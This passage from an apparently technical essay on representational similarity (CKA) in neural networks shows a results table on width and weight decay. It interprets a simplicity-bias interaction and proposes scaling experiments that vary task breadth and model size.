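| Tasks per network | Width 16, no decay | Width 64, no decay | Width 16, with decay | Width 64, with decay |
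|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Here width has an effect only when the bias is absent, so $I$ is −0.3, the opposite of what the simplicity bias hypothesis predicts. The table also shows why the effect of regularization shouldn't be averaged over breadth alone. At width 64, weight decay lowers CKA from 0.8 to 0.23 for networks with four tasks, because each network discards information its own tasks don't use, but it raises CKA to 0.94 for networks with 64 tasks.

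Nonlinear networks that learn new features may behave differently. If their alignment rises as width increases beyond the needed width, but only with weight decay, and untrained networks can't account for the rise, that would strongly support the simplicity bias hypothesis. If the rise is equally large at every level of decay, weight decay isn't responsible, though some other bias of the optimizer could be. Repeating the four decisive conditions with a different optimizer would test that possibility.

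### From small networks to large ones

The synthetic experiment takes little compute because all 135 networks are tiny. The same design with large models would take far more. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that one training run of its 7-billion-parameter model took 61,440 GPU hours. Training 135 such models would take about 8.3 million GPU hours, nearly as much as the 9 million the paper estimates for the entire project.

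Park acknowledges that it is unclear whether findings from the city map generalize to large natural settings. Even among small networks, results can differ between architectures. In the integer world of Meng and colleagues, transformers trained on more tasks steadily improved on a linear readout of tasks they had never learned, from 20% of the variance explained with one training task to 37% with sixteen. A simpler architecture trained on the same tasks showed no such trend.

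The direction of an interaction is more likely than its size to carry over from small networks to large ones, provided the two are in a comparable range. Width relative to what the tasks require is a better measure of this than parameter count. If today's large models use most of their units, as Yamins and Nayebi argue, they may still be narrower than their data require. They would then correspond to the experiment's narrow and medium networks, where capacity and breadth matter most, and the test of bias in networks wider than their tasks require would apply to few real models.

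Researchers could check this without training 135 large models. They could repeat only the four conditions that enter $I$, which combine two widths with two levels of weight decay, at several increasing scales. With five seeds per condition, each scale would take 20 runs. Before each increase in scale, they would use the results from the smaller networks to predict the next result and record that prediction. The 600 models of the visual cortex study show that controlled sweeps of this kind are feasible at moderate scale. If the interaction kept the same direction as the networks grew a hundredfold, researchers could reasonably expect the same in somewhat larger ones.

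Task breadth is harder to scale up, because nobody can count the tasks in ordinary text. Predicting the next word of a web page may require arithmetic, grammar or knowledge of geography. Removing documents on a subject also changes the vocabulary and the amount of data. A practical compromise is to mix synthetic tasks into ordinary text and vary the number of tasks while keeping the text and the total number of synthetic examples fixed. The experimenter would then measure alignment separately on synthetic inputs and on ordinary sentences. If alignment rose with the number of tasks only on the synthetic inputs, that would suggest that breadth affects only the part of the representation those tasks use.
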